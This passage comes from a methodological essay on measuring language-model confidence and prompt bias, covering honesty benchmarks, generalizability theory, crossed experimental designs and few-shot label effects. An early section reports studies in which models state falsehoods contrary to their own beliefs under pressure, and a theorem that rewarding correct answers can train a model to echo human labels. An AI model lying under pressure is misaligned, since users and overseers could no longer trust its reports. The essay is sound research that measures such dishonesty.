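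*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model's stated confidence towards an internal estimate of accuracy, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The estimate may be the model's credence, but predicting accuracy is not enough to make it one, because accuracy is only one of the four conditions that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets for a belief.

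Research on animal perception shows how rewarding correct answers can hide a bias. A moving background makes monkeys misjudge an object's direction, and some experimenters reward only correct judgements. Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, simulated a learner whose perception was off by 20 degrees with one background and by 10 degrees the other way with the opposite background. When rewarded for correct answers, the learner adjusted its decision rule for each background, and after about 20 sessions the measured biases had disappeared even though its perception had not changed. Training a language model on correct answers might likewise remove a prompt bias from the scores without changing the model's credence.

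### Accuracy and honesty

The two standards for scores have counterparts for plain answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the agent considers most probable. A model with a credence of 0.6 in each of the 1,000 claims is honest if it affirms them all, and truthful in the 800 cases where the claim is true. This definition of honesty ignores degrees of confidence, since "true" is the honest answer at a credence of 0.6 or 0.99. Faithfulness is stricter because it also requires the reported number to match the model's credence.

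Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information. They also prove that rewarding true answers may still fail to produce honest ones. For example, a person who labels computer code as correct or faulty might make no mistakes on the training examples but miss subtle faults in harder code. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct then earns the same reward in training as one that predicts the person's label, and their answers differ only on the harder code. A training method that depends only on behaviour and does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce either. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not give an estimate of how often it does.

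*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no questions. If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues take them as the model's belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the fact, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief.

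Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models tended to be more accurate but to contradict themselves more under pressure. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models in Dutch for government use, found a weak positive relationship between factuality and honesty scores. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first on factuality, with 0.76, and last on honesty, with 0.14.

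For degrees of confidence, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive a model's wording sounds with an estimate of its intrinsic confidence. For each step of written reasoning,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 76% of a set of legal questions correctly and 6% of a set of expert-level questions. Its overall faithfulness score, with confidence estimated by repeated sampling, was 0.68 on the first set and 0.65 on the second. Prompts designed to elicit more faithful wording raised accuracy in the reasoning models but left faithfulness about the same.

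The weak point of this work is that its measure of intrinsic confidence is itself a confidence score. Gani and colleagues estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways, with different results for the same text. Decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence computed from token probabilities, but 0.10 with confidence computed from repeated sampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty independent of how it is estimated. A low faithfulness score may therefore mean either that the wording misrepresents the model's credence or that the estimate of that credence is wrong.

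Some measures of honesty avoid this difficulty by dropping the comparison with a credence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores whether a model holds back, whether it avoids unqualified false assertions, and whether its stated confidence tracks correctness. All three are observable, but as with calibration, a model could score well by imitating a careful expert.

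### The missing zero

Ren and colleagues' method requires the neutral prompt to reveal what the model believes. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.45 in a claim, and the wording of the neutral question adds 0.5 to its log-odds. The score is then 0.57, so the model answers "yes", and a later "no" counts as a lie even though it matches the model's belief. Using more prompts would not necessarily expose the error.

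The reason is an *identification problem*. As with the constant offset model, the predicted scores stay the same if we add a constant k to every θ and subtract it from every offset d. We therefore cannot determine by comparing prompts which of them, if any, has an offset of zero.

Designers of school and psychological tests have studied this problem for decades. A question may be harder for one group of people than for another of equal ability, perhaps because of its wording, so a group's lower scores can come from lower ability or from unfair questions. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five questions whose true biases, in log-odds, are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth is fair, the estimated biases become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. The three fair questions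 now look biased, but these estimates fit the data as well as the true values do.

Prompts can be treated like test questions, and credences like ability. A researcher who chose the fifth prompt as the neutral one would report a credence of 0.6 as 0.77. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) cites a 2016 theorem by San Martín showing that, in the paper's model, data from at least three questions and large groups determine everything except a shift of this kind. One question known to be fair, which testers call an anchor, is enough to determine the shift. The equivalent here would be one prompt known to have no bias.

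Without an anchor, an analyst can choose the zero that minimizes the sum of the absolute biases, which sets the median bias to zero. This gives the right answer in Wallin and Huang's example, but it would fail if most of the prompts shared a bias, such as a preference for "Yes".

### When symmetry supplies a zero

Sometimes the design of the prompt does the work of an anchor. Take a question with two options, Fincher and Tarantino, and a model that favours the letter A. With Fincher at A, the preference raises the log-odds of Fincher by d. With the letters swapped it favours Tarantino, and so lowers the log-odds of Fincher by d. The two scores are

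s₁ = θ + d and s₂ = θ − d

so their average is θ and half their difference is d. If the model gives Fincher 0.90 at A and 0.60 at B, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. The estimate of θ is 1.30, a probability of 0.79, and the preference for A is worth 0.90. Permutation averaging extends the idea to longer lists of options.

The calculation assumes that the letter bias is equally strong for both names, and it removes only biases that change sign when the names are swapped. If common-token bias also favours "Fincher", it shifts both scores the same way and remains in the average. Swapping the names therefore corrects for the model's preference between letters, but the result may still be offset from its credence.

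Correcting for a preference for "Yes" requires a different symmetry, the one between a claim and its negation. Coherent credences in the two have opposite log-odds, while a preference for "Yes" adds the same amount to both. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and 0.50 for "Did someone other than Fincher direct Fight Club?", the log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Half the difference removes the preference and gives log-odds of 0.69, or a credence of 0.67 that Fincher directed the film. This standard for zero bias comes from probability theory, and using it requires assuming that the model's credences are coherent.

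An asker's suggestion has no such symmetry. Suppose the score for Fincher is 0.80 with no suggestion, 0.85 if the asker favours Fincher and 0.50 if the asker favours Tarantino. The midpoint of the last two scores in log-odds corresponds to 0.70, well below 0.80. Taking 0.70 as the credence assumes that the two suggestions shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, while taking 0.80 assumes that a prompt without a suggestion has no bias. The scores give no reason to prefer either assumption.

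Dong and colleagues face the same choice with their monkeys, whose responses combine a bias in perception with a general leaning towards one response. In one of their simulations, the perceptual biases are +20 and −10 degrees and the leaning is +10, so the measured biases are 30 and 0. Assuming that the perceptual biases are equal and opposite gives +15 and −15, which are both wrong. Subtracting the bias measured with a stationary background, which is 10, gives the right values. This works because the researchers have independent reason to expect no illusion when the background is still, and because they assume that the leaning is the same in every condition. Nobody has a comparable reason to call one phrasing of a question neutral.

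A suggestion may also be evidence, and then θ itself changes and there is no common credence to solve for. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) allows for this by comparing a claim with the model's judgement at the time of reporting, after any revisions. Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that claim new evidence. On either approach, a model that lowers its confidence because it has learned something is not being dishonest, and its later report should not be judged against its earlier credence.

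### Is a credence without a zero a discovery?

A critic may object that if the zero is a convention, so is the credence. This objection has more force for credences than for utilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which Keeling and Street discuss in a footnote, consistent preferences determine a person's credences uniquely but determine utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. A credence above 0.5 means a claim is more likely true than false, so if a convention can move a credence from 0.45 to 0.57, the researcher has not found out whether the model believes the claim.

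The choice of zero does not change the ratio of the odds of two claims, because adding k to every θ multiplies the odds of every claim by e^k. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.50 correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, a ratio of 4. Adding 0.98 to both log-odds gives odds of 10.7 and 2.7, and the ratio is still 4. A prompt that lowers both original log-odds by 1 gives scores of 0.60 and 0.27, which also keeps the ratio at 4. A new prompt could give a different ratio, so the claim that the ratio stays at 4 is a testable prediction and not just a convention.

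However, the ratio is constant only if the prompt shifts the log-odds of both claims equally. When the ratio changes, we can't tell from the comparison which claim the prompt affected, a limit that Wallin and Huang note for pairs of test questions. The scale of the log-odds must also be fixed. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves all log-odds and turns a ratio of 4 into 2, and a prompt with a slope of 0.5 does the same. If slopes vary freely between prompts, the data determine only the order of the claims and the relative sizes of the gaps between their log-odds.

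Under those conditions, a researcher can show that a model is more confident in one claim than in another, and by what factor the odds differ. The researcher must also justify a choice of zero point, the measured value that corresponds to even odds, before concluding that the model believes either claim.

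## Designing an experiment that separates the sources of variation

If a second prompt both reverses the options and adds the asker's opinion, comparing a claim's scores under the two prompts shows the total change but not how much each feature contributed. Varying one feature at a time separates the contributions, but it does not show whether the effect of one feature depends on the other. A *crossed* design, which tests every combination of the features' settings, shows both the effect of each feature and whether it depends on the others.

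### A two-by-two example

Suppose a model must say whether Fincher or Tarantino directed Fight Club. The researcher lists Fincher either first or second, and the asker favours either Fincher or Tarantino. The table gives invented log-odds for Fincher under the four prompts, with probabilities in brackets.

| | Asker favours Fincher | Asker favours Tarantino |
|---|---|---|
| Fincher listed first | 2.4 (0.92) | 0.4 (0.60) |
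| Fincher listed second | 1.4 (0.80) | −0.2 (0.45) |

The mean log-odds are 1.0. The *main effect* of a feature is the difference it makes, averaged over the settings of the other features. The two prompts that list Fincher first average 1.4 and the other two average 0.6, so option order moves the log-odds 0.4 to either side of the mean. The same calculation gives 0.9 for the suggestion. Adding both main effects to the mean predicts 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.3 for the top left cell, which is 0.1 too low. This discrepancy is the *interaction*, the part of a score that the main effects cannot explain. Its size is 0.1 in every cell.

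In a balanced design like this one, the squares of the effects add up to the variance of the four log-odds: 0.16 for order, 0.81 for the suggestion and 0.01 for the interaction, or 0.98 in total. The main effects therefore account for 99% of the variation, which means that the effects of the two features are nearly additive in log-odds. The prompt still matters, since the probability ranges from 0.45 to 0.92.

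Whether effects add up depends on the scale. In log-odds, moving Fincher to the top of the list has a larger effect when the asker favours him (an increase of 1.0) than when the asker favours Tarantino (0.6). In probabilities, it has a smaller effect when the asker favours Fincher (an increase of 0.12, from 0.80 to 0.92) than when the asker favours Tarantino (0.15, from 0.45 to 0.60). A researcher who reports an interaction must therefore say which scale it is on.

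### Items, repetitions and residuals

The example has only one question, so it cannot show whether the suggestion has the same effect on other questions. To test this, the researcher runs every prompt with every item in a set. The main effect of a prompt is then the offset d that all items share, and the interaction between item and prompt is the item-specific deviation g.

To measure g, a researcher needs repeated scores for each combination of item and prompt, so that the variation due to noise can be subtracted. With only one score per combination, g and noise are mixed together in the variation left unexplained by the main effects of items and prompts, and the researcher can't tell from the data how much comes from each.

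Statisticians call this unexplained variation the *residual*. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crosses 300 people with two essay tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. This gives 14,400 scores but only one for each combination, so the residual contains both the four-way interaction and error, which cannot be separated.

### Generalizability theory

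Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to deal with measurements that have several sources of error. Whereas classical test theory has a single error term, generalizability theory assigns a variance to each source, called a *facet*, such as the rater, the occasion or the wording, and to each interaction between facets. It replaces the true score with the *universe score*, the average over all the conditions to which the researcher wants to generalize. The researcher must specify those conditions.

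A facet is *random* if its settings are a sample from a larger set, and *fixed* if the researcher is interested only in the settings tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats questions and prompt wordings as random, because an evaluator could have drawn others, and models and temperatures as fixed, because evaluators choose them deliberately. In a study of prompt bias, rewordings are a natural random facet. Option order and the asker's suggestion are better treated as fixed, because a two-option question has only two orders and the study aims to measure the direction of the effect.

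Generalizability theory distinguishes relative from absolute reliability. Suppose the log-odds have a variance of 4 across items, prompts add shared offsets with a variance of 0.64, and item-by-prompt deviations, including noise, have a variance of 0.36. Relative reliability matters for ranking items under one prompt, such as finding which of two claims the model considers more credible. The shared offset doesn't affect the ranking, so the relative coefficient is 4/(4 + 0.36), or 0.92. Absolute reliability matters for judging the level of a score, such as whether it is above 0.5. The offset then counts as error, so the absolute coefficient, Φ, is 4/(4 + 0.64 + 0.36), or 0.80. Averaging over five randomly drawn prompts divides both error terms by five and raises the coefficients to 0.98 and 0.95. Even the absolute coefficient only measures agreement with the average over the chosen prompts.

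These calculations require good estimates of the variances, which a few prompts cannot provide. If prompt offsets follow a normal distribution, the variance estimated from three prompts falls between 0.03 and 3.7 times the true value in 95% of samples. With twelve prompts, the range is 0.35 to 2.0. This is why Louis Zhu's estimates from three wordings varied so widely. Across 200 simulated studies of the same judge, with 210 answers each, Φ ranged from 0.667 at the 5th percentile to 0.988 at the 95th.

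### Persona against prompt wording

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually complete crossed experiment. Researchers often instruct a language model to play a person, give it a personality questionnaire and interpret the answers as that person's. The experiment was designed to measure how much of the variation in the answers comes from the persona and how much from incidental features of the prompt.

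They tested 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered two questionnaires in five personas: the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements such as "Is talkative", and the Short Dark Triad, which covers traits such as narcissism. Four other components of the prompt each had five variants: the wording of the persona, the task instruction, the wording of the statement and the symbols for the answer options (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). Combining every persona with every variant gave 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 prompts for each statement.

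For each prompt, Schwager and colleagues read the probabilities of the five options directly from the model and rescaled them to sum to 1. They compared two prompts using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other. Each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves, and the results are added together. Moving half the probability one step, from "agree" to "strongly agree", gives a distance of 0.5, and moving it four steps, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", gives 2.

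The share of variation due to a component k follows from the squared distances d² between prompts:

SS_total = (1/N) × Σ d², over all pairs of the N prompts

R²_k = (SS_total − SS_within k) / SS_total

SS_within k applies the same calculation separately to the prompts that share a setting of k, and adds up the results. If prompts with the same option symbols give nearly identical answers while those with different symbols do not, SS_within is small and R² for symbols is close to 1. The *artifact share* then compares the four incidental components with the persona:

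artifact share = Σ R²_artifacts / (Σ R²_artifacts + R²_persona)

For example, if the persona has an R² of 0.10 and the four other components have 0.15, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, the artifact share is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The main effects together explain only 40% of the variation, and the artifact share excludes the other 60%.

On the Big Five questions, two prompts with the same persona and statement gave answers that differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the five-point scale, depending on the model. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the statement did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and Llama models to symbols. The artifact share exceeded 50% for most statements in most models. On the Short Dark Triad, its median was between 80% and 100% for most models.

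Larger models responded more to the persona, but some statements still had artifact shares above 50% at 14 billion parameters. The average distance between answers fell with size in two families, from 0.82 to 0.58 in Llama and from 1.05 to 0.58 in Qwen. It rose from 0.50 to 0.59 in Ministral and from 0.54 to 0.64 in Gemma. A small effect can mean that a model failed to process a component. Schwager and colleagues give this explanation for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which barely reacted to some components, because it barely reacted to the persona either.

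The artifact share also depends on the choice of personas. If the five personas have similar personalities, differences between them can explain little of the variation. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their short biographies may contain too little information about the traits the questionnaires measure. Using more sharply contrasting personas, such as a saint and a tyrant, would probably lower the artifact share without making the models less sensitive to option symbols. Reliability has the same weakness, since it drops when the items are too uniform.

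### Why another experiment finds almost no prompt effect

Messing applied generalizability theory to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The experiment crossed 200 questions, four prompt wordings, three models and three temperatures, with eight repetitions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, the interaction of question and model for another 10.5%, and the prompt terms for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

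Part of the contrast with Schwager and colleagues' result is in the denominator. Messing's percentages refer to the variance of the estimated mean accuracy, not of single answers. Leaving out models and temperatures, the variance of a mean over N questions and V prompts is

σ²_question/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_question×prompt/(N × V)

Suppose the variance is 4 for questions, 0.04 for the shared prompt effect and 0.5 for the question-specific prompt effect. For a single score, these sources account for 88%, 0.9% and 11% of the total variance. For the mean over 200 questions and four prompts, they account for 65%, 33% and 2%. Question-specific effects largely cancel in the mean, but adding questions does not reduce the shared effect. Prompts can therefore account for little of the variance in a benchmark average and still change individual answers considerably.

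The studies also measured different outcomes. Messing scored each answer as right or wrong, while Schwager and colleagues analysed probabilities. In the two-by-two example, when the prompt lists Fincher first, switching the asker's preference from Fincher to Tarantino lowers the model's confidence from 0.92 to 0.60 but doesn't change its preferred answer. When Messing re-estimated the variances on a log-odds scale, the prompt share rose to only 6.1%, but this estimate still used the same right-or-wrong scores.

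The models are another possible explanation. Messing used commercially served models that answered about 85% of the questions correctly, while Schwager and colleagues used only small models. The prompts also differed. Messing required every variant to keep the same answer format, but in Schwager and colleagues' experiment, the option symbols and answering instructions caused most of the movement.

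An excluded prompt shows how much this requirement matters. Messing's fifth wording lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran until the length limit cut them off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. The two experiments differ in outcome, models and prompts, so their results cannot show which difference matters most.

The prompt share measures the uncertainty that an evaluator ignores by using a single prompt. In Messing's simulations with Chatbot Arena data, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

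### Nested prompts

A factor is *nested* in another if each of its settings belongs to only one setting of the other. Schwager and colleagues' persona wordings are nested in this sense, since a rewording of one biography has no counterpart among the others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, treated all prompt changes as nested within questions. They altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases, and recorded whether each answer Y was correct. They then split the variance in two:

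Var(Y) = Var_items(mean of Y for each item) + Mean_items(variance of Y within each item)

Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all four prompts and another under only two of them. The questions' mean scores are 1 and 0.5, and the variance between those means is 0.0625. The variance within each question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, and the model's *brittleness*, the share of that total that lies within questions, is 67%.

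Brittleness was about half in most of the open models, which came from the Llama and Qwen families, and over a quarter in OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU, which Messing also used, prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance across models. The two studies used different denominators and also changed different parts of the prompt. Messing varied only the text around the questions, while Romanou and colleagues altered the questions themselves. By default, their typo generator gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled.

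The nested formula combines the shift that a prompt change causes across all questions with the deviations specific to each question. A misspelling that makes every question somewhat harder can therefore have the same brittleness as a rewording that helps half of the questions and hurts the other half. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to cross the type of change with the questions, which is possible because Romanou and colleagues applied the same types of change throughout.

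Their prompt component also includes noise, because they ran each prompt only once. They describe this component as an upper bound on the prompt's effect. The noise may not be negligible even at a temperature of zero. Messing cites a 2025 finding by Yuan and colleagues that differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at that setting.

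### Which prompts count as equivalent

All of these shares depend on the assumption that the variants have the same meaning. Researchers disagree about when that is true, and the rule they choose partly determines the result. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest rule. It argues that rephrasing whole sentences or reordering a scoring guide creates a new measuring instrument, whose reliability must be tested separately.

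| Source | Prompts are equivalent if | Example of an accepted change |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | They differ only in typos, line breaks or synonyms | A synonym for a verb |
| Messing | The task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring stay the same | A reworded instruction |
| Romanou and colleagues | The correct answer and the information needed to find it stay the same | Typos in about half the words |
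| Schwager and colleagues | Researchers might realistically use them for the same purpose | Options labelled A–E instead of 1–5 |

Romanou and colleagues checked their rule most thoroughly. They had a language model examine 2,400 altered questions from the four riskiest types of change, and it found only five that had lost crucial information, for example because a change had broken up the phrase "greater than". The model agreed with human experts in 94% of the cases that both examined.

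For confidence scores, however, two prompts should give the reader the same evidence about the claim, not just have the same correct answer. A badly misspelled question may have the same answer as the original but leave a careful reader less sure of what it asks, so lower confidence would be reasonable and not a bias. Even deliberate paraphrases can change the meaning. One of Schwager and colleagues' personas "sometimes procrastinate[s] on financial reviews", but a supposedly equivalent version has her struggling under economic pressure, which could affect her answers to questions about anxiety. Persona wording had one of the smaller effects in their experiment, so this difference cannot explain their main result.

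A rule for deciding which rewordings are equivalent can also be too strict. If researchers discard every rewording that changes a model's answers because they assume it must have changed the question, no prompt bias can appear in the data. They therefore need to decide which rewordings are equivalent before they see the model's scores.

### What a variance share conceals

A variance is an average of squares, so it does not show direction. An order effect of 0.4 contributes 0.16 to the variance whether the model favours the first option or the last. Two models can therefore have identical variance shares whether their biases are the same or opposite, although averaging their answers would reduce the bias only if the biases were opposite.

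The loss is greater when the analysis squares the outcome first. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school lessons. They put the ratings and a measure of how much the pupils had learned on a common scale, and their main analysis used the squared difference between the two. They attributed 15% of the variation in this squared error to the choice of model and prompt. Ratings that are too high and too low by the same amount have the same squared error, so a prompt that turned harsh ratings into equally lenient ones would appear to have no effect. Hardy and Kim also provide versions of the analysis that keep the sign of the difference.

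Each source's share of the variance also depends on which settings the researcher includes. In the two-by-two example, the suggestion contributes a variance of 0.81. Adding a third condition with no suggestion, whose score falls halfway between the other two, lowers that variance to 0.54, even though the suggestions have the same effect as before. Reporting the signed shifts in log-odds, here +0.9 and −0.9, avoids this problem.

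Looking only at main effects can also make a factor seem irrelevant when it has large interactions. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three language models judged whether replies were safe. The wording of the judging prompt alone accounted for under 0.5% of the variance, but its interaction with the choice of judge accounted for 12.4%. Rewording the prompt changed the judges' verdicts in different ways, and these changes nearly cancelled when averaged across judges.

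Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found a similar pattern when they gave nine models personality and moral questionnaires in Chinese and English. Five repetitions in the same language produced very similar results. Switching from English to Chinese tended to raise scores for respect for authority and lower those for fairness, by amounts that varied between models. Scores could therefore agree closely across repetitions and still depend on the language, and subtracting one constant from all the Chinese scores would not have corrected for the effect of language.

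When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of alterations to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than under any single alteration, and the result depended on which alteration came first. Schwager and colleagues estimated only main effects, which left a large part of the variation unexplained. That part must come from interactions between components, not random noise, because they computed one exact distribution for every combination of components, without sampling.

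Full crossing soon requires too many prompts, since eight features with three settings each give 6,561 combinations. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the political leanings of eight models with a sample of 300 combinations of eight features, spread evenly over the settings. This is enough to estimate the main effects, but it leaves the interactions in the residual.

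Debevc and colleagues also noticed that a balanced design can make an absence of opinion look like a moderate one. They varied the order of the answers to cancel out any habit of choosing the first. A model that always chooses the first answer then scores exactly in the political centre. Similarly, if a researcher swaps the options and averages the log-odds, a model that always answers "A" gets zero, which looks like a credence of 0.5. The two cases are easy to distinguish before averaging, because a model with a credence of 0.5 and no letter bias scores near 0.5 in both orders.

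### Sensitivity created by the scoring

The most direct challenge to reports of large prompt effects is that the scoring method may create them. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they first used a common method that takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. They then let each model write a reply and had a second language model judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

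On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the first method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Rankings of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, software that recognized equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

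Accuracy can stay stable across templates even when individual answers change, though. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and found that, for 48% of the questions, the replies were right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. These changes can cancel out when the researcher averages over questions, so the standard deviation of accuracy may not reflect them.

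The judge can recognize that "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" are the same answer, but it does not reveal whether the model gave that answer a probability of 0.60 or 0.92, which is what confidence research needs to know. A researcher who needs the probability has to check that the measured probability covers the answers the model would give. If a template leads the model to begin with "The answer is", the probability of "A" as the first token is a poor measure of which option the model would choose.

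Schwager and colleagues ran part of this check by measuring how much probability went to tokens other than the five options. These tokens received 10% to 15% of the probability in most models and over 30% in the two larger Ministral models, but only 0.1% in Qwen3-8B on the Big Five questions. Qwen3-8B's answers still differed by 0.63 steps on average between equivalent prompts, so these tokens cannot explain the whole effect. First-token probabilities may not match the answer a model writes out, and Schwager and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for written answers.

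### Measuring confidence itself

Hua and colleagues, Romanou and colleagues, and Messing's MMLU analysis measure accuracy. Choi and colleagues, Hardy and Kim, and Messing's safety analysis study ratings. Shao and colleagues, Debevc and colleagues, and Schwager and colleagues study survey answers. Schwager and colleagues read those answers from token probabilities, as a confidence study might, but a probability of 0.7 that a persona "agrees" that she is talkative is not a credence of 0.7 in a claim that could be true or false. These experiments show how to separate sources of variation, but their percentages don't estimate how much prompts affect confidence. Potash's experiment and Smolin and Wilder's do measure confidence, but neither crosses option order with the asker's opinion.

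Whether a model's spread of probability over the answers counts as noise depends on what the study measures. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of a political score into a part due to the prompt and a part due to this spread, which they call response entropy. In a survey, the spread is uncertainty about where to place the model. In a confidence study, the probabilities are what the researcher set out to measure, so treating their spread as noise would remove the measurement.

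A crossed experiment on confidence could use 200 factual questions, each with two candidate answers. Each question would appear with the candidates in both orders, with three conditions for the asker's opinion (none, in favor of one candidate, or in favor of the other), and in ten wordings that an independent reader had judged equivalent. This makes 60 prompts per question and 12,000 in all. The outcome would be the log-odds of one named candidate over the other, after adding together the probabilities of equivalent answers. The researcher would also record how much probability fell outside both candidates. The analysis would treat order and opinion as fixed factors, reported as signed shifts, and questions and wordings as random factors, reported as variances. Repeating a few hundred of the prompts would show how much the scores vary when the text stays the same, and asking for written answers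 to the same prompts would show whether the probabilities predict what the model writes.

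## Judging whether example labels and their order act as evidence

Bias from the examples in a prompt is hard to identify because their labels can carry real information. If three of the four film reviews in a prompt are positive, it may be reasonable to expect the next one to be positive too. A higher score for "positive" would then reflect a change in the model's credence, not an error. The order of the reviews usually carries no information. In both cases, researchers can use probability theory to calculate how large a reasonable shift would be and compare it with the shift they measure.

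### Majority-label and recency bias in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified both biases in GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. In the main experiment, they gave its 2.7-billion-parameter version four labelled sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, followed by an unlabelled one. They counted how often the model predicted "positive" on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

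When one label was more common in the prompt, the model usually predicted it far too often. But the last label could affect predictions more than the most common one. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, nearly 90% of predictions were negative. In a prompt with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came last.

Zhao and colleagues found similar effects in fact retrieval, where the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in" after seeing four completed examples. The model repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of cases, although a repeated answer was correct in only 24.7%. It overused the first, second, third and fourth answers by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points, respectively. The recency effect appears only in this overuse, because the model repeated the third answer more often overall than the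 fourth. The third answer was also correct more often.

### Shares of predictions and probabilities

All of these figures are shares of predictions, which can change much more or much less than the underlying probabilities. Suppose a prompt lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 0.69 for every review. The table shows the effect on two invented sets of reviews, each half positive and half negative. The text of each review moves the log-odds in the right direction, by 0.5 in one set and by 3 in the other.

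| Evidence in each review | Offset from the prompt | Predicted positive | Mean probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (±0.5) | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Weak (±0.5) | −0.69 | 0% | 0.34 |
| Strong (±3) | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Strong (±3) | −0.69 | 50% | 0.47 |

The same offset removes every positive prediction from the first set and changes none in the second, so a figure of 90% negative predictions doesn't measure how far the model's confidence moved. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probabilities themselves and found that the model labelled many negative reviews as positive. Raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%. That is a difference of 0.75 in log-odds, a moderate offset that had caused frequent errors.

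The repeated answers in fact retrieval have a similar explanation. Suppose that whenever a model lacks information about where an author was born, it gives London a probability of 0.25 and every other city less. Its best single guess for these authors is always London. If London is one of the example answers, the model repeats an example answer every time and is right a quarter of the time, even though its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Repeating example answers too often therefore does not prove that a model's credences are biased.

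### How far the labels should move a credence

To calculate a reasonable shift, let π be the *base rate*, the unknown share of positive reviews in the source of the examples. Before seeing any labels, assume that every value of π between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with k positive labels among n is π^k(1 − π)^(n−k). Bayes's rule then gives a beta distribution for π with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its mean is the probability that the next review is positive, before anyone reads it:

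P(next is positive) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

For three positives in four examples, this is 4/6, or 2/3. This calculation is the *Beta-binomial benchmark*. Reading the new review adds the evidence in its text:

log-odds of "positive" = evidence from the text + ln[(k + 1)/(n − k + 1)]

With three positive examples out of four, the last term is ln(4/2), or 0.69. This term does not depend on the new review, so rational learning about the base rate produces a constant offset. Finding a constant offset after unbalanced demonstrations therefore does not by itself show that the model has made an error.

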